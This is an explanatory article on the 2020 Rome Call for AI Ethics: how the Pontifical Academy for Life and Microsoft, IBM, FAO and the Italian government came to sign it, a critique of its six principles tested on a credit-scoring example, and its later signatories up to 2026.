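# The 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics: Origins, Signatories and Six Principles

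## How the Rome Call came about and who first signed it

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short voluntary document that sets out six principles for artificial intelligence (AI), including transparency, impartiality and privacy, and urges education and regulation to support them. Representatives of the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Signatories face no legal penalty for breaking it.

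The Pontifical Academy for Life is a Vatican advisory body on bioethics whose customary subjects are abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells. Three days before the signing, its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, explained why the Academy had taken up AI, in remarks that appear in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). Pope Francis had asked the Academy in a letter, *Humana Communitas*, to take a wider view of what "human life" means and to study fields such as robotics, nanotechnology and information technology. The Academy turned to the ethics of robotics in 2019 and then to AI. Paglia also saw a direct link to the Academy's older subjects, because medical decisions now combine human judgment with an algorithm's output, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for them.

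He added that the Academy also got involved because the people directly concerned had invited it. In an interview the same day for Vatican News' *Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), he made clear that he meant the technology companies. He said they knew that most of their managers were engineers with a technocratic outlook, and they felt an urgent need for someone to accompany them.

The Academy's specialist was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar with an engineering background who joined his order in 1999 and teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Paglia had made him a corresponding member in 2018 to work on AI. Benanti called what he wanted "algorethics", a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics" (the 2020 text of the Call has "algor-ethics"), and he is the person most likely to have coined the word. The Italian form, *algoretica*, is in the title of a book he published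 in 2018, *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* (*algocrazia*, or "algocracy", means rule by algorithms). Francis had taken up the word by November 2019, when he used it in a speech to a congress on child dignity in the digital world.

People use "algorethics" in different senses. At the press conference, Benanti used it for something close to engineering. He argued that a machine chooses by the numerical values in its data, so anyone who wants it to respect ethical values must find a way to express those as numbers too. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* gives his example of a system that grants or refuses bank loans, which must handle human values in a form it can process as well as execute code. Francis used the word for a new discipline, in which people from many fields would together review how technology enters human relationships.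 The Call's definition is less ambitious than either: algorethics is the ethical use of AI as defined by the six principles, with no requirement to express values as numbers. By 2023, in *The urgency of an algorethics*, Benanti himself spoke more loosely of "ethical guardrails".

### From a papal audience to a text

Benanti dates the first contacts between American technology companies and the Vatican to 2016 or 2017, according to *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025). The key meeting was on 13 February 2019, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spent 30 minutes with Francis in the lobby of the Pope's residence and told him that technology needed a human voice like the Church's (Catholic News Service, 2019). Smith and Paglia also told the Pope that they would sponsor a prize for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. The winner would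 receive 6,000 euros and an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters, and the runner-up 4,000 euros. The winner would also present the thesis at the Academy's February 2020 assembly on AI, which Smith said he would attend and which became the occasion for the signing.

Church and industry figures credit each other with starting the Call. *Abrahamic religions in favor of human-centered technology* (Tridente, 2023) quotes a book in which Paglia traces it to Smith, who had confided to him that Microsoft needed a kind of "soul supplement". *Slap-happy Pope to bless AI policy* (Fudzilla, 2020) reports that John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM, traced it to concerns about AI that Francis had raised more than a year earlier. Benanti's account is consistent with both. He told Tews that at a private audience in 2019, one technology leader pulled from his jacket a speech by the Pope on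 young people and digital technology, pointed to some passages, and said that the industry was scared too and that they should do something together. Benanti did not name the visitor, though Smith's audience fits the description.

Smith may also have influenced the Call's outline. In an interview with the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, he asked for strong ethical principles, new laws, people with new skills and reform of the labor market. The first three correspond to the Call's three headings (ethics, law and education), but this does not prove that he influenced them.

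Francis gave his best-known warning to the industry on 27 September 2019, at a seminar called "The Common Good in the Digital Age", which was organised by two Vatican departments other than the Academy. Executives from Facebook, Mozilla and Western Digital attended, according to Reuters' *Pope urges Silicon Valley to avoid slide towards new 'barbarism'* (2019). In the official text, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar* (2019), he warned that humanity would regress to "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest" if its so-called progress became an enemy of the common good. The press has often shortened this conditional warning to "a new form of barbarism", though the word "new" is not in the official text. As one example, Francis said that robots could spare people dangerous and repetitive work, or they could serve only profit and put thousands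 out of a job. He also told the seminar how hard it must be to define ethical principles in language that everyone could accept, which is more or less the task the Academy then took on.

According to public accounts, the Pontifical Academy for Life wrote the text. McCormick (2020), in the Wall Street Journal report *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, says the Academy drafted it while IBM and Microsoft hosted its representatives and gave feedback. In a later press note, the Academy described the Call as "ideato e promosso" (conceived and promoted) by the Academy, and Tridente adds that the document went to the Vatican's Secretariat of State for approval. None of these sources names whoever did the writing. Benanti is the obvious candidate, but Artdaily's profile of him, *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, says only that he helped organize the effort. *Renaissance*,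 on the Call's own website, says the six principles came out of the February 2020 event itself. That is hard to reconcile with the timetable, since the Vatican had announced the document, with two signatories lined up, on 10 February.

Paglia told the press that the Rome Call was a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed, "not an official text of the Academy". He also said that the Academy was not sponsoring anything or entering into exclusive partnerships with industry. In the week of the signing, however, the Holy See's Bambino Gesù pediatric hospital announced a separate project with IBM to work on an AI database for research into brain tumors and rare diseases in children.

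### The assembly and the signing

The Academy's assembly ran from 26 to 28 February 2020. It included private meetings for members and a workshop, "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health", which drew 356 participants from 41 countries, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM, Microsoft, Call for Ethical Use of AI* (2020). Of the workshop's subjects, the Academy was most familiar with health. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering who presented the programme alongside Paglia and Benanti, argued that AI must not be used to reduce the doctor's responsibility, and that medical systems need different kinds of validation depending on what they do.

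The signing took place on the last morning, at a free public event in the auditorium at Via della Conciliazione 4 (OFCS, 2020). The organisers called the event "renAIssance. For a Humanistic Artificial Intelligence". Benanti has explained the pun by saying that Silicon Valley programmers like to compare the Valley to Renaissance Florence, and that the Renaissance put human beings back at the centre, which is what he wanted for AI. The auditorium faces the Vatican but stands on Italian soil, and the document is likewise named after Rome rather than the Vatican. Benanti told Tews that he chose this name because the idea from the beginning was a non-denominational text that everyone could at least minimally accept.

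Rome Call's *The First Signatories* lists five people: Paglia, president of the Academy; Smith, president of Microsoft; Kelly, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of FAO; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for technological innovation and digitalization. Qu and Pisano seem to have joined late. The Vatican's announcement of 10 February, which survives in Explore AI Ethics' *Microsoft and IBM partner with Pontifical Academy for Life* (2020), names only Microsoft and IBM as first signatories and lists Qu among the guests. On 25 February, Benanti still mentioned only IBM, Microsoft and the Academy to reporters.

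In Fortune magazine, Kahn's *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (2020) wrongly lists David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, as a signer and omits Pisano. A report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, published in Quotidiano di Ragusa, makes the same mistake about Sassoli. According to the Call's website, he attended and gave an address. The organisers' press release, which the site carries as Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), mentions him only as a participant. In a speech three years later, Paglia named the same five signers, including Pisano, and thanked Sassoli for his "presence and applause", as Piccione (2023) reported in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*. The mistake probably came from the advance programme, which listed Paglia, Smith, Kelly, Sassoli and Qu as speakers at the signing, the same five people Fortune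 named as signers.

Pope Francis did not receive the executives as planned, though Kahn also wrote that the document "was presented to Pope Francis on Friday". Francis, then 83, was to meet them in the Vatican and give a speech, with a video stream to the conference. He said Mass early that morning but then postponed the day's official audiences because he was "slightly unwell", as his spokesman put it in Reuters' *Pope postpones official audiences but working from residence*. He had missed a service with Rome's priests the day before. He kept his private meetings at his residence, Catholic News Agency (2020) reported, and Paglia read out the speech for him.

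In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (2020), Francis wrote that important decisions in medicine, the economy and social life now combine human will with algorithmic inputs, and that it has become hard to tell what each contributed. He warned that algorithms extract data from the traces people leave online, and that whoever holds the data can control habits of thought and relationship for commercial or political ends, often without anyone noticing. In his view, a select few know everything about the rest of us without being known themselves. He called the technology a gift from God but denied that it is neutral. He went further than any of the companies' statements by concluding that it is not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and that society needs intermediate bodies that can speak for users and educators.

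Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, spoke mostly about timing. He argued that ethics achieves almost nothing once a product is "built and in the box", so it has to guide the choice of which projects to fund and every stage from research and design to production and distribution. He compared the moment to the years after the Second World War, when the experience of totalitarianism led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and urged his audience to act before a similar disaster occurred. Sassoli, in remarks recorded in Rome Call's *Speeches*, warned that AI could concentrate enormous power at the expense of the most vulnerable.

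### Why they signed

Paglia wanted a movement that public institutions, NGOs and more companies would join. He also said that companies that signed should have to make sacrifices in how they develop and distribute their products.

Smith gave general reasons for signing. He described the Call as an important step towards a thoughtful and inclusive conversation about technology and humanity, and told McCormick that signing affirmed Microsoft's commitment to develop and deploy AI with a clear focus on ethics. Kelly argued that people will have more confidence in AI when they see companies building it on an ethical foundation, which is as much a commercial reason as a moral one for a firm that sells AI to other businesses. He claimed in his speech that IBM does not simply hand its technology to anyone who will pay, but Kahn objected that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police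 what customers run on its cloud. The novelty of the Call also seems to have appealed to Kelly, who knew of no earlier case in which the Vatican had issued guidelines on a technology and asked a big technology company to sign them. Soon afterwards, in the Boston Globe article *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Kelly (2020) urged the leaders of all the great religions to join.

FAO's interest in the Call was food. The Call includes a line about using AI to secure sustainable food systems, which is oddly specific for so general a document. The Petri Dish's *Creating efficient food systems with AI* (2020) quotes this line alongside Qu's remark that FAO looks at digitalisation, big data and AI "as sources of hope" for transforming those systems. It is unclear whether the line attracted FAO or was added for its benefit. In an FAO statement on the first anniversary (2021), Qu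 said there would be about 10 billion people to feed by 2050. DevelopmentAid's *FAO chief urges AI to serve rural communities and shared prosperity* reports that Qu gave a simpler reason in 2026, recalling that Francis had invited FAO to be among the first to sign.

Pisano had the most practical aim of the five. She told Adnkronos that she wanted to apply ethical principles to companies that work with Italy's public administration, and wanted the administration itself to use AI transparently, inclusively and with respect for privacy. Only her stated reason had leverage behind it, because a government can choose its suppliers.

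Francis did not sign the Call. In the speech he described "the Call that you have signed today" as an important step, expressed support for the signatories and invited them to bring in others. FAO's announcement, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence's transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020), therefore accurately described the Call as a resolution "endorsed by Pope Francis". Benanti was less precise when he told Tews that the first signature was the Catholic Church's. Paglia signed first, on behalf of an advisory body, and he had been careful to say that the document was not an official text even of that body.

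## What the text says and what its six principles require

The Rome Call takes about ten minutes to read. The version on the Vatican's website, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has an introduction and three parts, headed Ethics, Education and Rights. The six principles are the best-known part but take up only a few lines at the end of Rights. Some of the more precise demands come earlier and are not included in the six principles.

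### Ethics, education and rights

The Ethics part opens with Article 1 of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. The drafters copied the article almost word for word, changing "brotherhood" to "fellowship". They also took from Article 2 a list of grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate, including race, sex, religion, political opinion and property. They mentioned neither God nor the Church. The political scientist Patrick Roberts, writing in RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), thought the Declaration's language had the advantage of working across religious and ethical traditions. He also noted that dignity, unlike a human right, is not enforceable in court.

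Under the Rome Call, technology counts as true progress only if it includes everyone without discrimination, aims at the good of humankind and of each individual, and cares for the planet. The Rome Call also requires that people be aware when they are interacting with a machine. This rule is more practical, because an inspector could check whether a company's chatbot makes clear that it is a machine. It is also fairly strict, since a notice that nobody reads would not satisfy it. The Rome Call also rules out ever using AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable, but it does not define exploitation.

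The education section requires the least of technology companies. It covers school curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology, lifelong learning for elderly people, and the use of AI to help people with disabilities learn and work. New school standards should go beyond digital skills and encourage pupils to work for the good of the community, even when they gain nothing from it. These are mostly jobs for education ministries, none of which was among the first signatories. The one item that does apply to companies is that elderly people should still have access to offline services as other services move online.

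The Rights part deals with law, and its main proposal is a "duty of explanation", under which people could find out the logic and criteria behind an algorithm's decisions, as well as its purpose. Including the purpose is useful because a lender could truthfully explain why an application failed without revealing that it designed its model to pick out the most profitable customers, who are not always the most likely to repay. But the Rome Call says only that it will be "essential to consider some form of" this duty, so it doesn't commit anyone to creating one.

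The Rome Call is firmer about regulation in general, saying that new forms of it "must be encouraged", especially for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights. Its only example is facial recognition, and it does not specify whether the law should license, restrict or ban the technology. Even so, this is a less patient position than Microsoft had taken in *The Future Computed* (2018), a book on the company's approach to AI, which said that governments should allow everyone "sufficient time" to work out principles and good practice before devising new laws.

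At the end of the Rights part, the drafters called for ethics "by design", meaning from the start of an algorithm's development, and for a consensus on principles among politicians, UN agencies, academics and NGOs. Oddly, that list omits companies. The six principles then appear as the definition of algorethics, which the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote. Signing the 2020 text therefore meant promising only to help promote the principles, whereas in the official website's summary, Rome Call's *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them.

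### The six principles and a refused loan

The website also gives a shorter wording of each principle. This wording dates back to at least 2022, when the RenAIssance Foundation (the Vatican non-profit that promotes the Call) and the Pontifical Academy for Life printed both versions together in a brochure, *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The short wording therefore explains the 2020 text rather than amending it, but it changes the meaning of at least three principles.

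Bank loans are a good test case because Benanti and Microsoft have both used them as examples. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system estimates that one applicant has a 70 percent chance of default, and the bank automatically refuses her a loan.

The 2020 wording on transparency is "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". "In principle" can mean "as a matter of principle" or "in theory, though perhaps not in practice". On the second reading, a bank complies as long as some engineer could explain a customer's score if required. The requirement also applies to systems, not to any particular person or organization. In Fortune, Kahn asked to whom a system must be explainable, which could be the people who build it, those who use it or those it affects. He added that some of the most effective algorithms are extremely hard for anyone to interpret,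 and that some researchers feared a strict rule would delay useful applications in medicine.

The duty of explanation is the best answer to Kahn's question. It is owed to "individuals" and covers criteria, purpose and logic, so the applicant should hear more than that her score was too low. It is a weaker answer to his point about algorithms that nobody can interpret. Microsoft had conceded in its book that publishing an algorithm rarely helps, and that deep neural networks typically produce nothing a person could read as a reason. It suggested describing the system's main elements clearly and checking whether a simpler model would do. On the website, AI systems must be "understandable to all", which drops "in principle" and makes the answer to Kahn's question "everybody". This is much harder to meet, because an explanation that satisfies the bank's auditors may mean nothing to the applicant.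 Refusing her without giving a reason would fail both versions, unless "in principle" is a loophole, but neither version specifies how much detail she should get.

The inclusion principle changed more. In 2020 it meant considering the needs of all human beings "so that everyone can benefit" and have the best possible conditions to develop. This is a positive duty to share the gains from AI, though it is unclear who owes it or whose needs come first. Suppose the bank refused the applicant because she had never borrowed and so had no credit history. It may have treated her like everyone else in that position, but she could still object under the 2020 wording, because a system that shuts out every first-time borrower does not benefit everyone. Under the website's version, systems "must not discriminate against anyone because every human being has equal dignity", and she would largely lose that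 objection. The change has some basis in the Ethics part, where including everyone and discriminating against no one form a single requirement. But the new wording no longer addresses what had worried Francis, according to Kelly's remarks in the RAND commentary, which was whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots.

Taken literally, the rule against discrimination is also too broad. The list from Article 2 includes property, so a bank that lends less to people who own less would break the rule. The Rome Call was presumably not meant to outlaw credit scoring, but it does not explain which differences in treatment count as discrimination.

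Responsibility is the only principle that identifies who must act. "Those who design and deploy" AI must proceed "with responsibility and transparency", which here means both the software company and the bank. This definition is circular and does not divide the blame between them. The website renames the principle "accountability" and explains that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". The brochure has this sentence under the old heading, so the content seems to have changed before the name did. The sentence adds a requirement, because people can act responsibly and still decline to answer for the result. The bank and its supplier can no longer both avoid responsibility by blaming each other or the computer. But the principle does not specify which of them should answer, or whether that means reconsidering the loan, paying compensation or only apologizing.

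The impartiality principle is worded as a command: "do not create or act according to bias, thus safeguarding fairness and human dignity". The website keeps the ban on bias but omits fairness and dignity. Under either version, the bank would be at fault if its system marked the applicant down for being a woman. Neither version defines bias, which matters in harder cases. Suppose that people from one district have defaulted more often than people from another. If the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone, it will probably turn down more people from the first district. To approve the same share from each, it would have to hold them to different standards. Either policy could be considered fair. Microsoft takes a position in its book, saying that people in similar financial circumstances should get the same recommendation.

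The reliability principle contains almost no detail. The 2020 text says AI systems "must be able to work reliably", and the website says AI "must be reliable". Kahn objected that researchers disagree about how to measure an algorithm's robustness, and the text does not address this. Microsoft's book explained that in the loan case, an accurate score can still lead to a questionable refusal. If 100 applicants have a 70 percent score, about 70 will default, but a bank that refuses them all also turns away the 30 who would repay. The book also described a medical system that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others. This was true, mainly because these patients got faster and fuller care. A hospital that acted on this pattern might have sent them home.

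The security and privacy principle requires systems to "work securely and respect the privacy of users", and the website's wording is nearly the same. A leak of the applicant's bank statements would clearly breach this principle. Strictly speaking, though, the user of a credit-scoring system is the bank, and the applicant is only someone whose data it processes. The principle is presumably meant to protect her too, but it gives no guidance on which data the bank may collect.

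Privacy can also conflict with impartiality. To find out whether its system treats ethnic minorities worse, the bank has to know applicants' ethnicity, which many people would rather not tell a bank. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) noticed a similar tension when they reviewed 84 sets of AI guidelines. Removing bias seems to require ever larger and more diverse datasets, while privacy means giving people more control over their data. Transparency can also conflict with reliability if the bank cannot explain its most accurate model. The Call doesn't rank its principles, so in both cases the bank would have to choose for itself, and it could cite a principle to support either choice.

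### The charge of vagueness

Kahn expected critics to call the document vague and impractical, as they had called earlier charters. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, had already argued that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and normative disagreement. He also argued that AI development lacks much of what makes principles work in medicine, such as common aims, a professional history and proven ways to put principles into practice. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, concludes that turning the Call's principles into design methods still "presents significant challenges".

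IBM's signature illustrates Mittelstadt's point. The Call's rule against bias has no exceptions, yet IBM's own 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency state that bias "can never be fully eliminated". IBM may well be right, but it signed a principle it did not think anyone could meet, unless it read the principle as a goal.

In the press release of 28 February 2020 on the Rome Call website, Paglia described the text as a "first attempt" to formulate shared ethical criteria and a contribution to a common language. In the Call's defence, he never presented it as a finished code, and a document meant for companies, governments and international bodies would probably have failed if it had prescribed a formula for fair lending. Some parts are also less vague than others. Legislators could turn the duty of explanation into law, and product teams could build in the rule that people must know when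 they are dealing with a machine. But on the website, signatories commit only to the six principles, which include neither requirement.

### Earlier principles from Microsoft, IBM and others

The six principles can hardly have surprised Microsoft, which had published six of its own in 2018. Each corresponds to one of the Call's.

| Rome Call (2020) | Microsoft (2018) | IBM (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | New technology must be transparent and explainable |
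| Inclusion | Inclusiveness | No separate principle |
| Responsibility | Accountability | No separate principle |
| Impartiality | Fairness | No separate principle, but a promise to address bias |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety | No separate principle |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security | Data and insights belong to their creator |
| No separate principle | No separate principle | The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence |

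Some of the wording is also similar. Microsoft's accountability principle applies to "the people who design and deploy AI systems", much like the Call's principle of responsibility. The website's terms "understandable" and "accountability" are even closer to Microsoft's. Microsoft gave feedback on the draft, so some borrowing is plausible, though these terms were common by 2020. Smith also made four requests in the Vatican newspaper, from ethical principles to labor market reform. *The Future Computed*, the blog post by Smith and Shum that announced the book, had already listed all four, so Smith had them ready before he met Francis in 2019.

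IBM's list is a poorer match. IBM has claimed on its media site that the Call's six principles are "also proposed" in its Principles for Trust and Transparency, but that document lists only three, and the 2026 version of IBM's page still lists three. A generous reader can find inclusion, bias and privacy in the explanatory paragraphs, but reliability is harder to find there.

The Call's principles were also typical of AI guidelines in general. Jobin and colleagues examined 84 guidelines and found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The text surrounding the Call's principles is more unusual because it emphasizes sustainability and dignity, which appear in only 14 and 13 of the 84 documents. None of the six principles includes care for the planet, however. Jobin and colleagues found that the existing guidelines left dignity undefined, and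 the Call does not define it either.

### What the text omits

The Call does not ban any type of AI system. Kahn noted that campaigners had criticised earlier charters for avoiding explicit prohibitions on facial recognition in government surveillance, algorithms in criminal justice and autonomous weapons. The Call treats facial recognition as something to regulate but does not mention criminal justice or weapons. Its only reference to international peace is in a sentence about digital security. The omission of weapons was convenient for Microsoft, which had recently won a Pentagon cloud contract that, according to Kahn, would include AI applications for warfare. There is no evidence that the drafters left weapons out for this reason.

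The Call also gives the refused applicant no right to appeal or to have a person review her case. Roberts raised a similar concern within weeks of the signing. He imagined an impenetrable system that bars someone from a plane without explanation, and noted that people can usually appeal against US no-fly lists. By 2020, some of the guidelines in Jobin and colleagues' review already included a right to challenge decisions, and EU data protection law let people contest many fully automated ones. Francis later went further than the Call, telling a gathering of religious leaders in January 2023 that it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, according to L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023).

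The Rome Call also does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. This omission was normal at the time. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 sets of principles and found that most did not cover superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. But IBM, one of the Call's first signatories, had declared in its principles of January 2017, which SwissCognitive (2017) reposted, that the technology "will and should remain within human control". The six principles include no equivalent. A later addendum, signed in Hiroshima, covers generative AI, which was not yet a mass-market product in 2020.

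The Vatican has since addressed some of these gaps in its own teaching. Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) includes a section on weapons and AI. He wants decisions on human rights, justice and warfare to stay under meaningful human control, according to CADE's *Pope Leo XIV calls for AI governance centred on human dignity*. The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) adds that he wants people to be able to contest algorithms that influence public life, and independent bodies to oversee them. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* (2026) quotes his warning that credit decisions may pass entirely to systems that "do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness". An encyclical does not amend the Call, so none of this is part of what Microsoft, IBM and the others signed.

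## How the Call spread from 2021 to 2026

On 12 April 2021, just over a year after the signing, Pope Francis created the first organisation specifically to promote the Call, the RenAIssance Foundation. Paglia had proposed it, and it took its name from the 2020 launch event. The foundation has "public canonical juridical personality", meaning it is a legal person under Church law and acts in the Church's name. It is also an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, roughly a body through which the Academy carries out its own work. It has its seat at the Academy and is listed on Vatican City's register of non-profit organisations.

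The Foundation's job is to encourage ethical reflection on AI, work with states, universities and companies to spread the Call, and raise money for these efforts. In practice it is hard to tell apart from the Academy. Paglia was president of both until Renzo Pegoraro succeeded him in 2025, and Andrea Ciucci, a priest, is secretary general of both. Benanti is the Foundation's scientific director.

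Little is public about the RenAIssance Foundation's finances. Its website asks for donations by bank transfer. In March 2025 the site listed five people (Paglia, Benanti, Ciucci, a project manager and someone in charge of communication) but did not say which of them drew a salary. The foundation's *Mission Report* (2023), which covers the year to October 2023, gives no figures for income, spending or staff. It also names no donors, so readers cannot tell from the report whether companies that sign the Call also help pay for its promotion.

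The Foundation also has a study centre, which produced its first paper in April 2023. The paper, by Simona Bonini Baldini, covers the "digital shadow" of migrants and the use of AI in managing migration. For a second part, the Foundation planned to interview Germany's federal migration office, the Immigration Policy Lab and the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. Francis had told religious leaders that January that an algorithm must not decide someone's life and future, and he gave asylum seekers as his example, according to the text printed in L'Osservatore Romano. The report lists research last among the Foundation's tasks and collecting signatures first, as "a lever for the adoption of algorethics".

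### Universities, rabbis and sheikhs

Eight universities, most of them not Catholic, were the first large group to sign after 2020. They signed at a "Global University Summit" that the Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame held in Indiana on 26 and 27 October 2022. The eight were Notre Dame, Florida, Johannesburg, Navarra in Spain, Chuo in Japan, SWPS in Poland, the Catholic University of Croatia and Schiller International University.

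The Foundation counts 28 universities at the summit, while the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* counts 36. Eight of them signed the Call. According to the Lab, those eight had come for that purpose, so there is no evidence that the summit persuaded any university to sign. Participants also suggested a shared catalogue of courses and joint pressure on accrediting bodies to make AI ethics a compulsory part of the curriculum.

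Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, who sat on the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, was the Jewish signatory. The Muslim signatory, Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, stood in for Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads both the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates. Paglia signed again beside them. He said that the joint signing reflected an urgent need to build "paths of peace, mutual respect, dialogue" (RenAIssance Foundation, 2023). The 2020 text hardly mentioned peace, which has since become the main theme of the Call's events. Francis welcomed the group's wish to include "the other great world religions", a step Kelly of IBM had urged three years earlier.

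In September 2023 a group of deans from Latin American universities signed the Call during a visit to the Pope. The *Mission Report* includes a photograph and says they signed "enthusiastically", but it does not say how many deans signed, who they were, or whether they signed for their universities or for themselves.

Technology companies were slower to join. The networking and security company Cisco signed on 24 April 2024, apparently the first big technology company to do so since Microsoft and IBM. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed after an audience with Francis. In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Robbins said the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust in technology. Benanti used the occasion to list practical requirements for ethical AI, including large, unbiased datasets, access to infrastructure and skilled people.

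Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, followed, signing the Call at the Academy's headquarters on 30 April, according to Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*. The Foundation called this "The Anglican Signature" on its news page, although an archbishop of Canterbury cannot bind the other churches of the Anglican Communion.

### Hiroshima

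The Foundation had planned since at least 2023 to bring in what it called the Eastern religions at an event in Hiroshima, as a reminder of what technology can destroy. The Academy held the event on 9 and 10 July 2024 with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, the Chief Rabbinate's commission for interreligious relations and the Japanese branch of Religions for Peace, an international interfaith network. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counts eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen nations. Those represented included Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís. The new signatories signed the Call in the Peace Memorial Park, in front of Japanese officials and representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco.

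The meeting produced two further documents. The organisers presented one of them, the Hiroshima Appeal, which repeated that people should use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet. It also called for peaceful solutions to every conflict and an immediate end to all armed conflicts. As the press office summarised it, the Appeal set no new rule for AI, and it addressed its demand for a ceasefire to the international community, not to technology companies.

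Benanti's Hiroshima Addendum on Generative AI dealt more directly with the technology. The 2020 text does not mention generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or other content, such as chatbots. The Addendum calls for ethical governance of these systems as "an ongoing and iterative process" with a sustained commitment from everyone involved, according to the Holy See Press Office's release for the first day. This change of emphasis is useful because the Call relies heavily on ethics "by design", which works best when a designer knows what a system is for. A bank's credit-scoring system has one purpose, but people use the same chatbot to write poems, check symptoms and draft contracts. Its designers cannot foresee every use, so someone has to keep monitoring it after its release. The Addendum's status is its weakness, because neither press release mentions any of the three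 technology companies signing it, although all three sent executives to Hiroshima and IBM's research director, Dario Gil, said that the company "renews its commitment" to the Call.

The second day's release also claimed that the Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet". It based this on a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, and on its own statement that leaders of all the major religions had now signed. The previous day's release had referred more cautiously to leaders from "most" of the world religions.

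Even if both premises are right, the conclusion does not follow. People who tell a pollster that they are Hindu or Buddhist have not authorised anyone to take a position on AI for them, and neither Hinduism, Buddhism nor Islam has a single head who could take one for all its followers. The 2023 Muslim signature came from a Sunni scholar's organisation in the Emirates. In January 2026 the Foundation added a Shia body, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, which it would probably not have needed if one sheikh could sign for all Muslims. The Catholic case is not much stronger, because Paglia signed only for an advisory body.

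The signatures at least suggest that clergy from very different traditions read the text and found it acceptable. That is close to what Benanti wanted from a non-denominational document, though a text this general is easier to agree on.

Some of the religious signatories' networks have continued to use the principles. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) sets out all six for a discussion of how to prevent AI from deepening violence and exclusion. Most of its wording comes from the Call's website, but it makes the reliability principle more specific with the phrase "consistent, accurate, and trustworthy results".

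### Later signatories and notable absentees

Two more large companies joined in 2025, Qualcomm on 13 June and Salesforce on 27 October. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chip designer Qualcomm, said that the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles" in a company statement (Qualcomm, 2025). Salesforce sells business software, including AI agents that carry out tasks for its customers. Its president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, signed at the Academy and spoke of "deepening" an existing commitment, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce all presented the Call as matching what they already believed or did. Pegoraro expected more of them, saying that a company like Salesforce could build ethics into the "DNA" of AI and that this mattered more than stating abstract principles.

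The newest signatories are much smaller. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation added the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute, the Imam Mahdi Association and the Roya Institute for Global Justice, a human rights group. They are an odd fit for the criteria on its *Join Us* page, where the Foundation says it wants organisations whose "size, credibility, and impact" could give AI ethics a "decisive acceleration" in strategic sectors. Education is one of those sectors, but a school in Dallas seems unlikely to have that effect. Either the Foundation applies its criteria loosely or it values breadth more than the page suggests.

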